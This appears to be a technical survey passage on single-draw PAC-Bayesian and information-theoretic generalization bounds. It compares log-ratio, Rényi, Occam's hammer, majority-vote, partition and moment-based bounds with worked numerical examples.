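The log ratio varies a lot relative to its mean only when $D$ is small, and then the confidence term makes up much of the numerator, so the bound hardly changes. Viallard and colleagues report log ratios for neural networks with posteriors of this kind, and the spread agrees with the formula. In three of their settings, the averages were 719, 2,364 and 0.92, with spreads of 39, 69 and 1.32, compared with 38, 69 and 1.36 from the formula.

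When the prior and posterior have different variances, the log ratio still stays close to the relative entropy as long as many weights contribute. For 1,000 weights with a posterior standard deviation 100 times smaller than the prior's and the same mean, the relative entropy is 4,105 and the standard deviation of the log ratio is only 22. The log ratio is a sum of one term per weight, and the terms' independent fluctuations largely cancel.

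### When the two bounds differ

The averaging fails if one random choice determines most of the log ratio. An extreme case is the learner that flips an internal coin and memorises its 10,000 examples with probability 0.05. We can use the marginal $P_W$ as the prior here because we know the data distribution. The log ratio is then 0 when the learner returns its fixed rule. When it memorises, the log ratio is about 100,000, because the returned function is one of roughly $e^{100{,}000}$ that other datasets would have produced.

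The relative entropy is the average of the two cases, about 5,000 on almost every dataset. At $\delta=0.01$, the corrected square-root bound on the posterior-averaged gap is therefore 0.50, although the true value is close to 0.025. The single-draw bound is 0.021 in the 95% of runs that return the fixed rule. In the other 5% it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, which is appropriate because the returned function has a gap of 1/2. The data-dependent bound can be far below 1/2, the smallest valid constant bound, on most runs because it depends on the drawn hypothesis.

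A posterior that mixes several separate groups of networks could behave the same way if some groups lie much further from the prior than others.

### Occam's hammer

*Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) derives a similar bound without exponential averages. It starts from any bound that holds, at any chosen failure probability, for a hypothesis fixed in advance. For a countable class, the union bound lets each hypothesis $w$ use the failure probability $\delta Q(w)$, a result known as Occam's razor. This result doesn't help with continuous weights, because each $w$ then has $Q(w)=0$.

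Suppose instead that the posterior is the prior restricted to a set $A$, which may depend on the data but always has prior probability $a$. Let each hypothesis have its own bound with failure probability $\delta a$. On average over datasets, the hypotheses whose bounds fail have total prior probability at most $\delta a$. Even if they all lie inside $A$, they make up on average at most a fraction $\delta a/a=\delta$ of it, so the bound for the drawn hypothesis fails with probability at most $\delta$. The extra term relative to a fixed hypothesis is $\log(1/a)$, which is exactly the log ratio.

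If the posterior density varies, a second prior, over the possible values of the inverse density, takes the place of the constant $a$. With a particular choice of it, Blanchard and Fleuret obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(W,Z)\,\|\,L(W)\bigr)\le\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{n}+\frac{\max\{\imath_Q(W,Z),0\}}{n-1}$$

whenever the training loss is below the population loss. The right side can't be negative.

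"Occam's Hammer" left open whether the exponential method could give a single-draw bound as precise as its own. The 2020 theorem shows that it can, with a slightly smaller confidence term. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is 8.3, while the $\log(n/\delta)$ in Occam's hammer is 12.2. Occam's hammer has the advantage of working with any bound for a fixed hypothesis, including the exact binomial tail, which is the most accurate one for the 0–1 loss.

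### A term that does not vary with the draw

Viallard and colleagues replace the log ratio with a quantity that depends on the posterior but not on the draw. It is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{dP}{dQ}(W)\Bigr)^\alpha\Bigr],$$

which tends to the relative entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. Their theorem states that, for any positive function $\phi(w,z)$ and any fixed learning rule, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

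$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\phi(W,Z)\le D_\alpha(P(W|Z)\|Q)+\frac{2\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac2\delta+\log\mathbb{E}_Z\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[\phi(W,Z)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\bigr].$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality twice, with failure probability $\delta/2$ each time. The first use bounds $\phi$ at the draw by $2/\delta$ times its posterior average. Hölder's inequality then bounds that average in terms of the Rényi divergence and an average over the prior. The second use bounds the average over the prior, which still depends on the training set.

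If we choose $\phi$ so that the left side equals $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(W,Z)\|L(W))$, the last term is at most $\log(2\sqrt n)$. For $\alpha=2$, the order that Viallard and colleagues use for neural networks, this gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(W,Z)\,\|\,L(W)\bigr)\le\frac{D_2(P(W|Z)\|Q)+\log(16\sqrt n/\delta^3)}{n}.$$

The confidence term is larger than that of the log-ratio bound by $\log(8/\delta^2)$, which is 8.1 at $\delta=0.05$. Viallard and colleagues point out that this adds only 0.0016 to the right side with 5,000 examples.

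The divergence itself matters more. For Gaussians with equal variances it is $\alpha D$, where $D$ is the relative entropy, so it is $2D$ at $\alpha=2$. The log ratio exceeds $2D$ only if it lies more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ standard deviations above its mean, which is about 2.2 for $D=10$ and 7 for $D=100$.

A smaller $\alpha$ removes most of the difference. The part of the bound that depends on $\alpha$ is $\alpha D+\bigl(2+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\bigr)\log\frac2\delta$, and its minimum, at $\alpha=1+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/D}$, is

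$$D+2\sqrt{D\log\frac2\delta}+2\log\frac2\delta .$$

At $\delta=0.05$, the middle term is 2.7 standard deviations of the log ratio. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, the Rényi bound is therefore about as large as the log-ratio bound is for a very unlucky draw. One must choose $\alpha$ before seeing the data, but a rough guess is enough. For example, $\alpha=1.1$ gives a smaller bound than $\alpha=2$ whenever $D$ exceeds about 37.

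The table compares the bounds for Gaussians with equal variances, a relative entropy of 500, a training loss of 0.02, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. The numerator is $n$ times the limit on the binary relative entropy.

| Bound | Numerator | Limit on population loss |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayesian (average over the posterior) | 508 | 0.100 |
| Markov's inequality applied to the average | 20,360 | 0.886 |
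| Log ratio, at its mean | 508 | 0.100 |
| Log ratio, two standard deviations above | 572 | 0.107 |
| Blanchard and Fleuret, log ratio at its mean | 512 | 0.100 |
| Rényi, α = 1.1 | 600 | 0.110 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1,016 | 0.152 |

Viallard and colleagues accept the looser bound because it is easier to minimise. They report that the log ratio's variance makes training less stable and that minimising the Rényi bound gives better results. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also see the dependence on the drawn hypothesis as the main disadvantage of single-draw bounds.

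Although the log ratio varies by only a few percent, it causes trouble because its gradient is much noisier than its value. In the Gaussian case, the gradient with respect to the posterior mean is $(m-v+\varepsilon)/s^2$. The useful part, $m-v$, has length $s\sqrt{2D}$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has length about $s\sqrt d$ for $d$ weights. With a million weights and $D=1{,}000$, the noise is about 22 times as long as the useful part.

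To avoid the noise, one can minimise a PAC-Bayesian bound, which contains the mean of the log ratio, then draw one network and evaluate the log-ratio bound for it. The theorem applies to this procedure because the minimisation is part of the learning rule.

Another advantage of the log ratio over the Rényi divergence is that it depends only on the sampled hypothesis and the data, not on the whole class of hypotheses. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) notes this and uses the log ratio to derive bounds with arbitrary complexity measures. Bastian and colleagues take both theorems as the background for their 2026 work on majority votes.

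## From a random draw to a deterministic predictor

Most deployed models use the fixed weights that training produces, without a final sampling step. If the weights are continuous, single-draw bounds do not apply to such a model, because any one weight vector has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, which makes the density ratio infinite.

Gaussian noise makes the ratio finite, but the relative entropy grows quickly as the noise shrinks. If the prior has a fixed standard deviation, each halving of a small posterior standard deviation $s$ adds about $\log 2\approx0.69$ per weight, or 693,000 for a million weights. If the prior has the same standard deviation as the posterior, each halving quadruples the relative entropy.

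Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, but this rarely helps. A uniform prior over 32-bit weights adds $32\log2\approx22$ per weight to the complexity term, and with 10,000 examples the square-root bound on the gap exceeds 1 once there are more than about 900 weights.

The simplest way around the problem is to add the noise once and deploy the noisy weights, which a single-draw bound covers. The deployed predictor then loses whatever accuracy the noise destroys. The bound does not carry over to the original weights, because it may fail on a set of draws with small probability, and that set could include the original weights, since the probability of drawing them exactly is zero.

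### The mean of the posterior

One can bound the loss of the trained weights themselves by centring a Gaussian posterior on them and relating the loss at its mean $m$ to the posterior-averaged loss. PAC-Bayesian bounds hold for all posteriors at once, so $m$ can be any weights that training produces.

If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality gives $L(m)\le\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[L(W)]$, so any PAC-Bayesian bound on the right side also bounds $L(m)$. However, the bound contains the average training loss of the noisy models, which is at least as large as the training loss at $m$. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the difference is exactly $s^2$ times the mean squared length of the inputs. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that this kind of term need not shrink as $n$ grows. The argument covers the fitted model in linear and logistic regression, but it does not apply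 to neural networks because their losses are not convex in the weights.

Margins provide a route for neural networks. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and the margin loss at level $\gamma$ is the fraction of examples with margin at most $\gamma$. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) restrict the posterior to weights that change every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every input. The margin then changes by less than $\gamma/2$. If the network at $m$ misclassifies an example, all the noisy networks have a margin below $\gamma/2$ on it, so

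$$L^{0\text{–}1}(m)\le\mathbb{E}_{W}[L_{\gamma/2}(W)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{W}[\hat L_{\gamma/2}(W,Z)]\le\hat L_{\gamma}(m,Z).$$

A PAC-Bayesian bound for the margin loss at $\gamma/2$ connects the two inequalities. The result applies to the trained network without noise. But training examples that the network classifies correctly by a small margin count as errors, and the noise must be small enough to keep margin changes within the limit on every possible input. Such small noise makes the relative entropy large. Arindam Banerjee and colleagues (2020) let the noise change some margins by more than the limit. According to Lemire Paquin et al., this adds a term that falls exponentially with the margin but does not vanish as $n$ grows.

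### Smooth losses

Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace these inequalities with an identity. Let $J(m,z)=\ell(m,z)-\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[\ell(W,z)]$ be the difference that the noise makes to the loss on example $z$, known as the Jensen gap. Then

$$\mathrm{gen}(m,Z)=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]+\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{Z'\sim\mu}[J(m,Z')]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nJ(m,Z_i)\Bigr).$$

A PAC-Bayesian bound limits the first term on the right. The term in brackets is a generalisation gap with $J$ in place of the loss. If the loss and the network's outputs are smooth in the weights, $J$ is at most of order $s^2$. Since $m$ depends on the data, the bound must hold for all means within some radius $R$. The proof achieves this using the Rademacher complexity of the functions $J$.

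For a linear predictor with one output, inputs of length at most 1, a prior centred at zero, and a loss between 0 and 1 whose second derivative is at most $\beta$, the result is

$$L(m)\le\hat L(m,Z)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\beta Rs}{\sqrt n}+4\beta s^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\|m\|^2/(2s^2)+\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

Every added term vanishes as $n$ grows, and the bound contains the training loss at $m$ itself. The noise is now used only in the proof, but its size $s$ still affects the bound. For $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$, $\|m\|=R=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, roughly the value for a sigmoid loss, the added terms come to 0.50 for $s=0.1$, 0.097 for $s=1$ and 0.23 for $s=3$. The bound requires $s$ to be fixed in advance, and allowing a choice from a grid of values adds another term.

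For neural networks, the bound depends on the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The theorem therefore requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. The 0–1 loss is not smooth either, so a smooth loss that lies above it must replace it.

The bound covers the network that someone would deploy, but so far it is too loose to be useful. Lemire Paquin et al. trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and compared their smoothness bound with a margin bound from Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj (2022). At the true sample size, both bounds equalled 1. To compare them, they evaluated the formulas as if there were $6\times10^9$ or $10^{11}$ examples, at least 100,000 times as many as MNIST's training set contains. They also replaced worst-case derivatives with the largest values seen during training,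 so the resulting figures are not guarantees. With a learning rate of 0.01, the smoothness bound grew as network width to the power 0.27 and the margin bound as width to the power 0.76, while the test error barely changed. With a learning rate of 0.05, the powers were closer, at 0.38 and 0.46.

The derivative terms were more useful as a training penalty. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 4,096, a penalty based on them raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer network from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%.

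### Majority votes

Another way to remove the randomness is to let all the hypotheses vote, each weighted by its posterior probability. If the vote is wrong on an example, hypotheses with at least half of the total weight are wrong on it. By Markov's inequality, the vote's population loss is at most twice the posterior-averaged loss. This "factor-two" bound needs no assumption beyond the 0–1 loss.

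For a binary linear classifier with a spherical Gaussian posterior, the majority vote makes the same predictions as the mean weight vector because, for any input, more than half of the Gaussian's probability mass is on weight vectors that give the same label as the mean. The factor-two bound therefore applies to the ordinary trained classifier. A neural network at the posterior mean can disagree with the vote, so using the guarantee would require running many networks for each prediction. For random forests and other ensembles, the vote is already the model people use.

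The factor of two ignores the main reason for voting, which is that independent errors cancel. Suppose 101 voters have equal weights and each is wrong on 30% of examples, independently of the others. The vote is wrong on about 0.001% of examples, but the factor-two bound is 60%. Bastian and colleagues review three refinements:

- The second-order bound is four times the probability that two randomly drawn voters are both wrong. In the example it is 37%.
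- The C-bound also uses how often two voters disagree, and gives 4.9%.
- The binomial bound is twice the probability that at least half of $N$ drawn voters are wrong. With $N=100$ it is below 1%, but the relative entropy in the PAC-Bayesian bound is multiplied by $N$.

These figures assume that the error rates are known. Estimating them from data loosens all of the bounds.

### An exact relation for one classifier

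In October 2025 Leblanc and Germain proposed a framework that includes the factor-two bound as its worst case. Take any classifier $w$ and any posterior $P$. Let $e_1$ be the posterior-averaged error on examples that $w$ gets wrong, and $e_0$ the same average on examples that $w$ gets right. Then $L(P)=e_1L(w)+e_0(1-L(w))$, where $L(P)$ is the posterior-averaged loss, and so

$$L(w)=\frac{L(P)-e_0}{e_1-e_0}\qquad\text{if } e_1\neq e_0 .$$

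The formula is exact, but $e_0$ and $e_1$ are unknown. Bounding $L(w)$ from above requires lower bounds on $e_0$ and $e_1$ and an upper bound on $L(P)$, which PAC-Bayesian theory provides. Leblanc and Germain give statistical lower bounds for a classifier fixed before seeing the data. These are of little practical use, since Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the loss of such a classifier directly.

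For a learned majority vote they use lower bounds that hold with certainty. When the vote is wrong, the wrong voters hold at least half of the weight, so $e_1\ge1/2$, which together with $e_0\ge0$ gives the factor of two. Often no group of voters holds exactly half, and then $e_1$ is at least the smallest total above one half that a group can have. With three equal voters that total is 2/3, and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. If one voter has all the weight, the factor is 1. With hundreds of similar weights, some group's total is very close to one half and the improvement disappears. Finding the smallest total above one half is an instance of the partition problem, which is hard in general but took about a tenth of a second or less in the experiments.

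Leblanc and Germain tested this "partition bound" on 12 datasets, using simple one-threshold rules as voters for the seven binary tasks and random forests of 200 trees for the other five. They compared it with the factor-two, second-order, binomial and C-bounds, and with a VC-dimension bound. The partition bound was the lowest on all 12 datasets, and the abstract reports an improvement of up to a factor of 2. The table shows seven of the datasets. Each entry gives the bound, then the test error of the vote it covers, both in percent.

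| Dataset | Factor-two | Binomial | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.2 / 4.8 | 12.6 / 1.1 | 6.1 / 4.8 |
| Svmguide1 | 17.4 / 7.0 | 22.0 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 7.0 |
| Adult | 46.9 / 22.2 | 51.4 / 24.1 | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| Pendigits | 12.0 / 2.5 | 15.5 / 1.5 | 8.9 / 1.4 |
| MNIST | 26.9 / 8.0 | 35.8 / 4.3 | 23.6 / 22.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7 / 17.1 | 49.9 / 13.0 | 26.6 / 25.4 |
| Sensorless | 16.8 / 4.1 | 15.3 / 3.0 | 1.4 / 0.4 |

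On Mushrooms and Svmguide1, the partition bound is exactly half the factor-two bound, and the test errors are the same. When the posterior draws a single voter and $e_0$ is bounded below by zero, the bound can be halved only if $e_1=1$, so each of these votes probably consists of one rule. An ordinary bound for a finite class already covers a single rule from a fixed list. Something similar seems to have happened on MNIST, where the vote with the best bound makes five times as many errors as the one trained with the binomial bound.

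Leblanc and Germain acknowledge the trade-off with accuracy. They also tried posteriors that draw a whole vector of vote weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over non-negative weights that sum to one. On MNIST, this version has a test error of 4.3% and a bound of 31.3%, compared with a binomial bound of 35.8% at the same accuracy. The much larger gain on Sensorless may be due to a weak baseline, since Bastian et al. later obtained a binomial bound of 1.05% on that dataset.

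### One drawn vote

Bastian and colleagues avoid the factor of two by going back to a random draw. They build on 2021 work by Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues, who used a Dirichlet posterior over vote weights and bounded the average loss of votes drawn from it. That guarantee requires drawing a new vote for every prediction. Bastian and colleagues instead draw one weight vector, keep it for all predictions, and apply to it the single-draw theorems of Rivasplata and colleagues and of Viallard and colleagues. The density ratio is finite and easy to compute because the prior and posterior are both Dirichlet distributions.

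They ran each method ten times on 15 datasets with $\delta=0.05$. The table gives mean bounds in percent. "Average vote" is the bound of Zantedeschi et al., and the last column is the test error of the vote trained with the log-ratio bound.

| Dataset | Factor-two | Binomial | Average vote | One vote, log ratio | One vote, Rényi | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 75.73 | 80.36 | 42.17 | 51.45 | 54.77 | 26.77 |
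| Mushrooms | 12.30 | 11.44 | 4.68 | 5.95 | 6.60 | 1.93 |
| Adult | 46.93 | 41.04 | 24.82 | 26.79 | 27.32 | 24.07 |
| Protein | 112.64 | 127.29 | 59.00 | 59.17 | 60.27 | 55.43 |
| MNIST | 47.16 | 30.78 | 15.94 | 16.04 | 16.60 | 14.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.20 | 44.25 | 22.56 | 22.61 | 23.26 | 21.35 |

On the larger multiclass datasets, keeping one vote performs almost as well as averaging over all of them. On Haberman, which has only 306 examples, it performs nine percentage points worse. The log-ratio bound was tighter than the Rényi bound on every dataset. Training on MNIST took about 2,340 seconds with the log ratio, 2,160 with the Rényi divergence and 5,040 with the exact average.

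A tight bound can again come with a poor model. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the test error was 24.07% in all ten runs. About that share of people earn more than $50,000, so the vote probably predicts a low income for everyone. The vote trained with the binomial bound had a test error of 16.21%, although its bound was looser, at 41.04%.

In the binary experiments, where the voters are fixed in advance, the guarantee applies to the deployed vote itself, provided its weights involve one random draw. A vote that uses the posterior's mean weights would need the factor-two or partition bound instead.

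The multiclass guarantee is less direct. Each half of the data trains one set of trees and evaluates the vote of the other set. The theorem bounds the average loss of the two votes, so it covers a system that picks one of them at random for each prediction. It does not cover a single vote that merges both sets of trees, which is what most users of a random forest would want. For a system that uses only one of the two votes, an intermediate step of the proof bounds each vote separately, using half of the examples.

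## Turning expectation bounds into tail bounds

The single-draw bounds above depend on the information density at one particular pair of hypothesis and dataset. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) bounds the expected gap by $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z)/n}$, which depends only on the mean of that density, the mutual information. This bound does not determine how often the gap is large, and mutual information limits that probability only weakly.

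### Where the factor 1/δ comes from

The most direct route is to bound the mean absolute gap and apply Markov's inequality. Xu and Raginsky show that this mean is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2(I(W;Z)+\log2)/n}$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the absolute gap is at most $1/\delta$ times that bound. Because the factor $1/\delta$ is outside the square root, the number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows like $1/\delta^2$.

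A better argument puts the factor $1/\delta$ inside the root. It is easiest to follow for a deterministic learner, a case that Bassily and colleagues sketch. The mutual information is then the entropy of the output, which is the mean of $\log(1/P_W(W))$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner returns a hypothesis for which this logarithm is at most $I(W;Z)/\delta$. At most $e^{I(W;Z)/\delta}$ hypotheses satisfy this condition, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. A union bound over them replaces the $\log M$ in the bound for a finite class with $I(W;Z)/\delta$. The bound has to allow for values this large because a logarithm with mean $I(W;Z)$ can equal $I(W;Z)/\delta$ on a fraction $\delta$ of the runs.

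For randomised learners, Bassily and colleagues use a form of the data-processing inequality: asking the same yes-or-no question of two distributions cannot increase the relative entropy between them. Here the two distributions are the true joint distribution of hypothesis and data, and the one in which they are independent. The question is whether the absolute gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Under independence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a yes to $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. The relative entropy between the two original distributions is $I(W;Z)$, so the probability of a yes under the true distribution can't be much larger unless $I(W;Z)$ is large. For the 0–1 loss this gives

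$$\Pr_{Z,W}\bigl(|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\frac{I(W;Z)+\log2}{2n\varepsilon^2-\log2}.$$

Bassily and colleagues measure information in bits and print 1 in place of both $\log 2$ terms. That makes their limit about 1.44 times as large as it needs to be. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density*, state a slight refinement. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

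$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\frac{I(W;Z)+H_b(\delta)}{\delta}+\log2\Bigr)},$$

where $H_b(\delta)=-\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$.

Xu and Raginsky reach the same dependence on $\delta$ by a thought experiment. Suppose that the absolute gap exceeds some $\alpha$ with probability above $\delta$. Run the learner on about $1/\delta$ independent training sets, and let a monitor who knows the population losses pick the run with the largest absolute gap. With probability above 1/2, at least one run has a gap above $\alpha$, so the monitor's expected gap is above $\alpha/2$. But the runs together carry at most $I(W;Z)/\delta$ of information, and the monitor's choice adds at most $\log(2/\delta)$. The expectation bound, applied to the monitor's pick, therefore limits $\alpha/2$, which gives

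$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\frac{I(W;Z)}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 8 in place of 2 doubles the bound.

Xu and Raginsky describe the number of examples needed as logarithmic in $1/\delta$ when the information is small enough, for instance when $I(W;Z)\le\delta\log(2/\delta)$. This bound is 0.18 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.0076 nats, about a hundredth of a bit, at $\delta=0.001$. A learner that extracts as little as 0.0076 nats from its data can hardly have learned anything.

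### The information in the memoriser

The learner that occasionally memorises its 10,000 examples shows that no general bound in terms of $I(W;Z)$ alone can avoid the factor. Its memorised function answers 1 on the training inputs with label 1 and 0 everywhere else. It therefore records which 5,000 or so of the $10^{12}$ possible inputs carried that label, and the entropy of this record is about 100,600 nats. If an internal coin decides whether to memorise, the information density is about 100,600 when the learner memorises and 0 when it returns the fixed rule. So

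$$I(W;Z)\approx 100{,}600\,q,$$

which is 5,030 for $q=0.05$. The expectation bound is then 0.50, although the true expected gap is 0.025.

If a general single-draw bound had a factor $c(\delta)$ in place of $1/\delta$, it would have to cover a memoriser with $q$ slightly above $\delta$. The memoriser's gap is 1/2 with probability $q$, which exceeds the bound's allowed failure probability $\delta$, so the bound must be at least 1/2. For $\sigma=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, this requires the quantity in parentheses to be at least 5,000. Apart from a logarithmic term, that quantity is $c(\delta)\cdot100{,}600\,\delta$, so $c(\delta)$ must be at least about $1/(20\delta)$.

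The 20 arises because this learner is wasteful, using about ten nats of information per training example. The learner that Bassily and colleagues constructed uses only about 0.69. With probability between $1/n$ and $4/n$, it names one of roughly $4\cdot2^n/n$ functions, which takes about $n$ bits. Its mutual information is therefore at most about four bits, however large $n$ is. For $\delta$ just below this learner's failure probability, the same calculation gives a factor of at least about $0.72/\delta$, so at that confidence level the published dependence on $\delta$ is correct and its constant is nearly so.

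Mutual information is also nearly the same for the two versions of the memoriser. If the dataset determines when to memorise, the learner is deterministic and its mutual information is only about 0.2 nats higher. Yet only this version has datasets on which the posterior-averaged gap reaches 1/2. A PAC-Bayesian bound in terms of $I(W;Z)$ must hold for both versions, so it also contains a $1/\delta$.

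One way to avoid weakening the bound is to change the learner. Bassily and colleagues mention standard confidence boosting, which trains on several separate parts of the data and uses a further part to pick the best result. If one run fails with probability at most 0.1, three independent runs all fail with probability at most 0.001. However, each run has fewer examples, and the selection step adds its own error. The improvement applies to the combined procedure and doesn't tighten the bound for a single run of the original learner.

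### The tail of the information density

To get a better dependence on $\delta$ for a given learner, one has to know more about the information density than its mean. Hellström and Durisi use a lemma from hypothesis testing, the problem of deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. For distributions $P\ll Q$, an event $E$ and any number $\gamma$,

$$P(E)\le P\Bigl[\log\frac{dP}{dQ}\ge\gamma\Bigr]+e^{\gamma}\,Q(E).$$

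The proof splits $E$ into the part where the density ratio is below $e^\gamma$ and the part where it is at least $e^\gamma$. The first part's probability under $P$ is at most $e^\gamma$ times its probability under $Q$. The second part lies inside the event that the ratio is at least $e^\gamma$. Information theorists call this result the strong converse lemma because it gives sharper limits on the error rates of tests than the data-processing inequality does.

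Let $P$ be the true joint distribution, $Q$ the product of the marginals, and $E$ the event that the absolute gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds $Q(E)$ as before. Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\gamma+\log\frac{2}{\delta-\Pr[\imath(W,Z)\ge\gamma]}\Bigr)} .$$

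This holds for every $\gamma$ large enough to make the denominator positive. Since the right side is a constant, we can choose the best $\gamma$ without a correction.

For the memoriser with $q=0.05$, the bound is close to the smallest valid constant when that constant is small. At $\delta=0.1$, any $\gamma$ slightly above 0 makes the tail probability 0.05, and the bound is 0.014, while the smallest valid constant is 0.010. The bound in terms of $I(W;Z)$ is 1.6 at the same $\delta$, which is vacuous. At $\delta=0.04$, $\gamma$ has to be about 100,600 or more, so the bound exceeds 2, but no constant below 1/2 is valid at this $\delta$.

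### Moments

Knowing the whole tail is a lot to ask. The moments of the information density say less, but they may be easier to control. Define

$$M_t=\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[|\imath(W,Z)-I(W;Z)|^t\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/t}.$$

For $t=2$ this is the standard deviation. Markov's inequality, applied to the $t$-th power of the deviation, shows that the information density exceeds $I(W;Z)+M_t/(\delta/2)^{1/t}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. Using that value as $\gamma$ in the tail bound gives

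$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(I(W;Z)+\frac{M_t}{(\delta/2)^{1/t}}+\log\frac4\delta\Bigr)} .$$

Hellström and Durisi also derive this from their exponential inequality, and print $\log(2/\delta)$. The factor $\delta^{-1/t}$ falls quickly as $t$ grows: at $\delta=0.001$ it is 1,000 for $t=1$, 32 for $t=2$ and 2.4 for $t=8$. (The introduction of their longer paper gives the dependence as $1/\delta^t$, but the formulas there have $\delta^{-1/t}$.)

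Higher moments help only if they are not much larger than the lower ones. In the memoriser with the internal coin, $M_t$ is about $100{,}600\,q^{1/t}$. When $\delta$ is below $q$, the moment term is above 100,600 for every $t$, so the bound is useless. At the opposite extreme, a deterministic learner returns each of $k$ hypotheses equally often, so its information density is always $\log k$ and every $M_t$ is zero. If $\log k=5{,}030$, it has the same mutual information as the memoriser, but its bound is 0.50 at both $\delta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.001$.

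The PAC-Bayesian counterpart uses moments of the relative entropy $D=D(P(W|Z)\,\|\,P_W)$ over training sets. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\frac{(\mathbb{E}_Z[D^t])^{1/t}}{(\delta/2)^{1/t}}+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr)} .$$

For $t=1$ this is the mutual-information bound derived earlier, with its factor $1/\delta$. It is not the tighter of the two relaxations for every learner, although Hellström and Durisi regard it as tighter because $D$ is never negative and so allows a simpler use of Markov's inequality. If $D$ is nearly the same on all datasets, as it is for the memoriser with the internal coin, this formula still multiplies $D$ by $(2/\delta)^{1/t}$, whereas taking moments of the deviation from the mean, as in the single-draw bound, would add almost nothing.

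### α-mutual information and maximal leakage

In 2019 Amedeo Esposito, Michael Gastpar and Ibrahim Issa obtained a logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ by replacing the mutual information with a family of larger quantities. For $\alpha>1$, the $\alpha$-mutual information is

$$I_\alpha(Z;W)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_W}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[e^{\alpha\,\imath(W,Z)}\bigr]\bigr)^{1/\alpha}\Bigr],$$

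where the inner average treats $Z$ as independent of $W$. It tends to $I(W;Z)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. The exponential gives rare, large values of the information density much more weight than an ordinary mean does.

The bound follows from Hölder's inequality, and Hellström and Durisi use the same steps for the random-subset setting. Write the probability of a large gap as an average under independence:

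$$\Pr_{Z,W}(E)=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_W}\,\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[\mathbf 1_E\,e^{\imath(W,Z)}\bigr].$$

For each fixed hypothesis, Hölder's inequality separates the indicator $\mathbf 1_E$ from the exponential, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of $E$. Averaging over hypotheses gives

$$\Pr_{Z,W}(E)\le\Bigl(2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Bigr)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\exp\Bigl(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,I_\alpha(Z;W)\Bigr).$$

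Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(I_\alpha(Z;W)+\log2+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\frac1\delta\Bigr)} .$$

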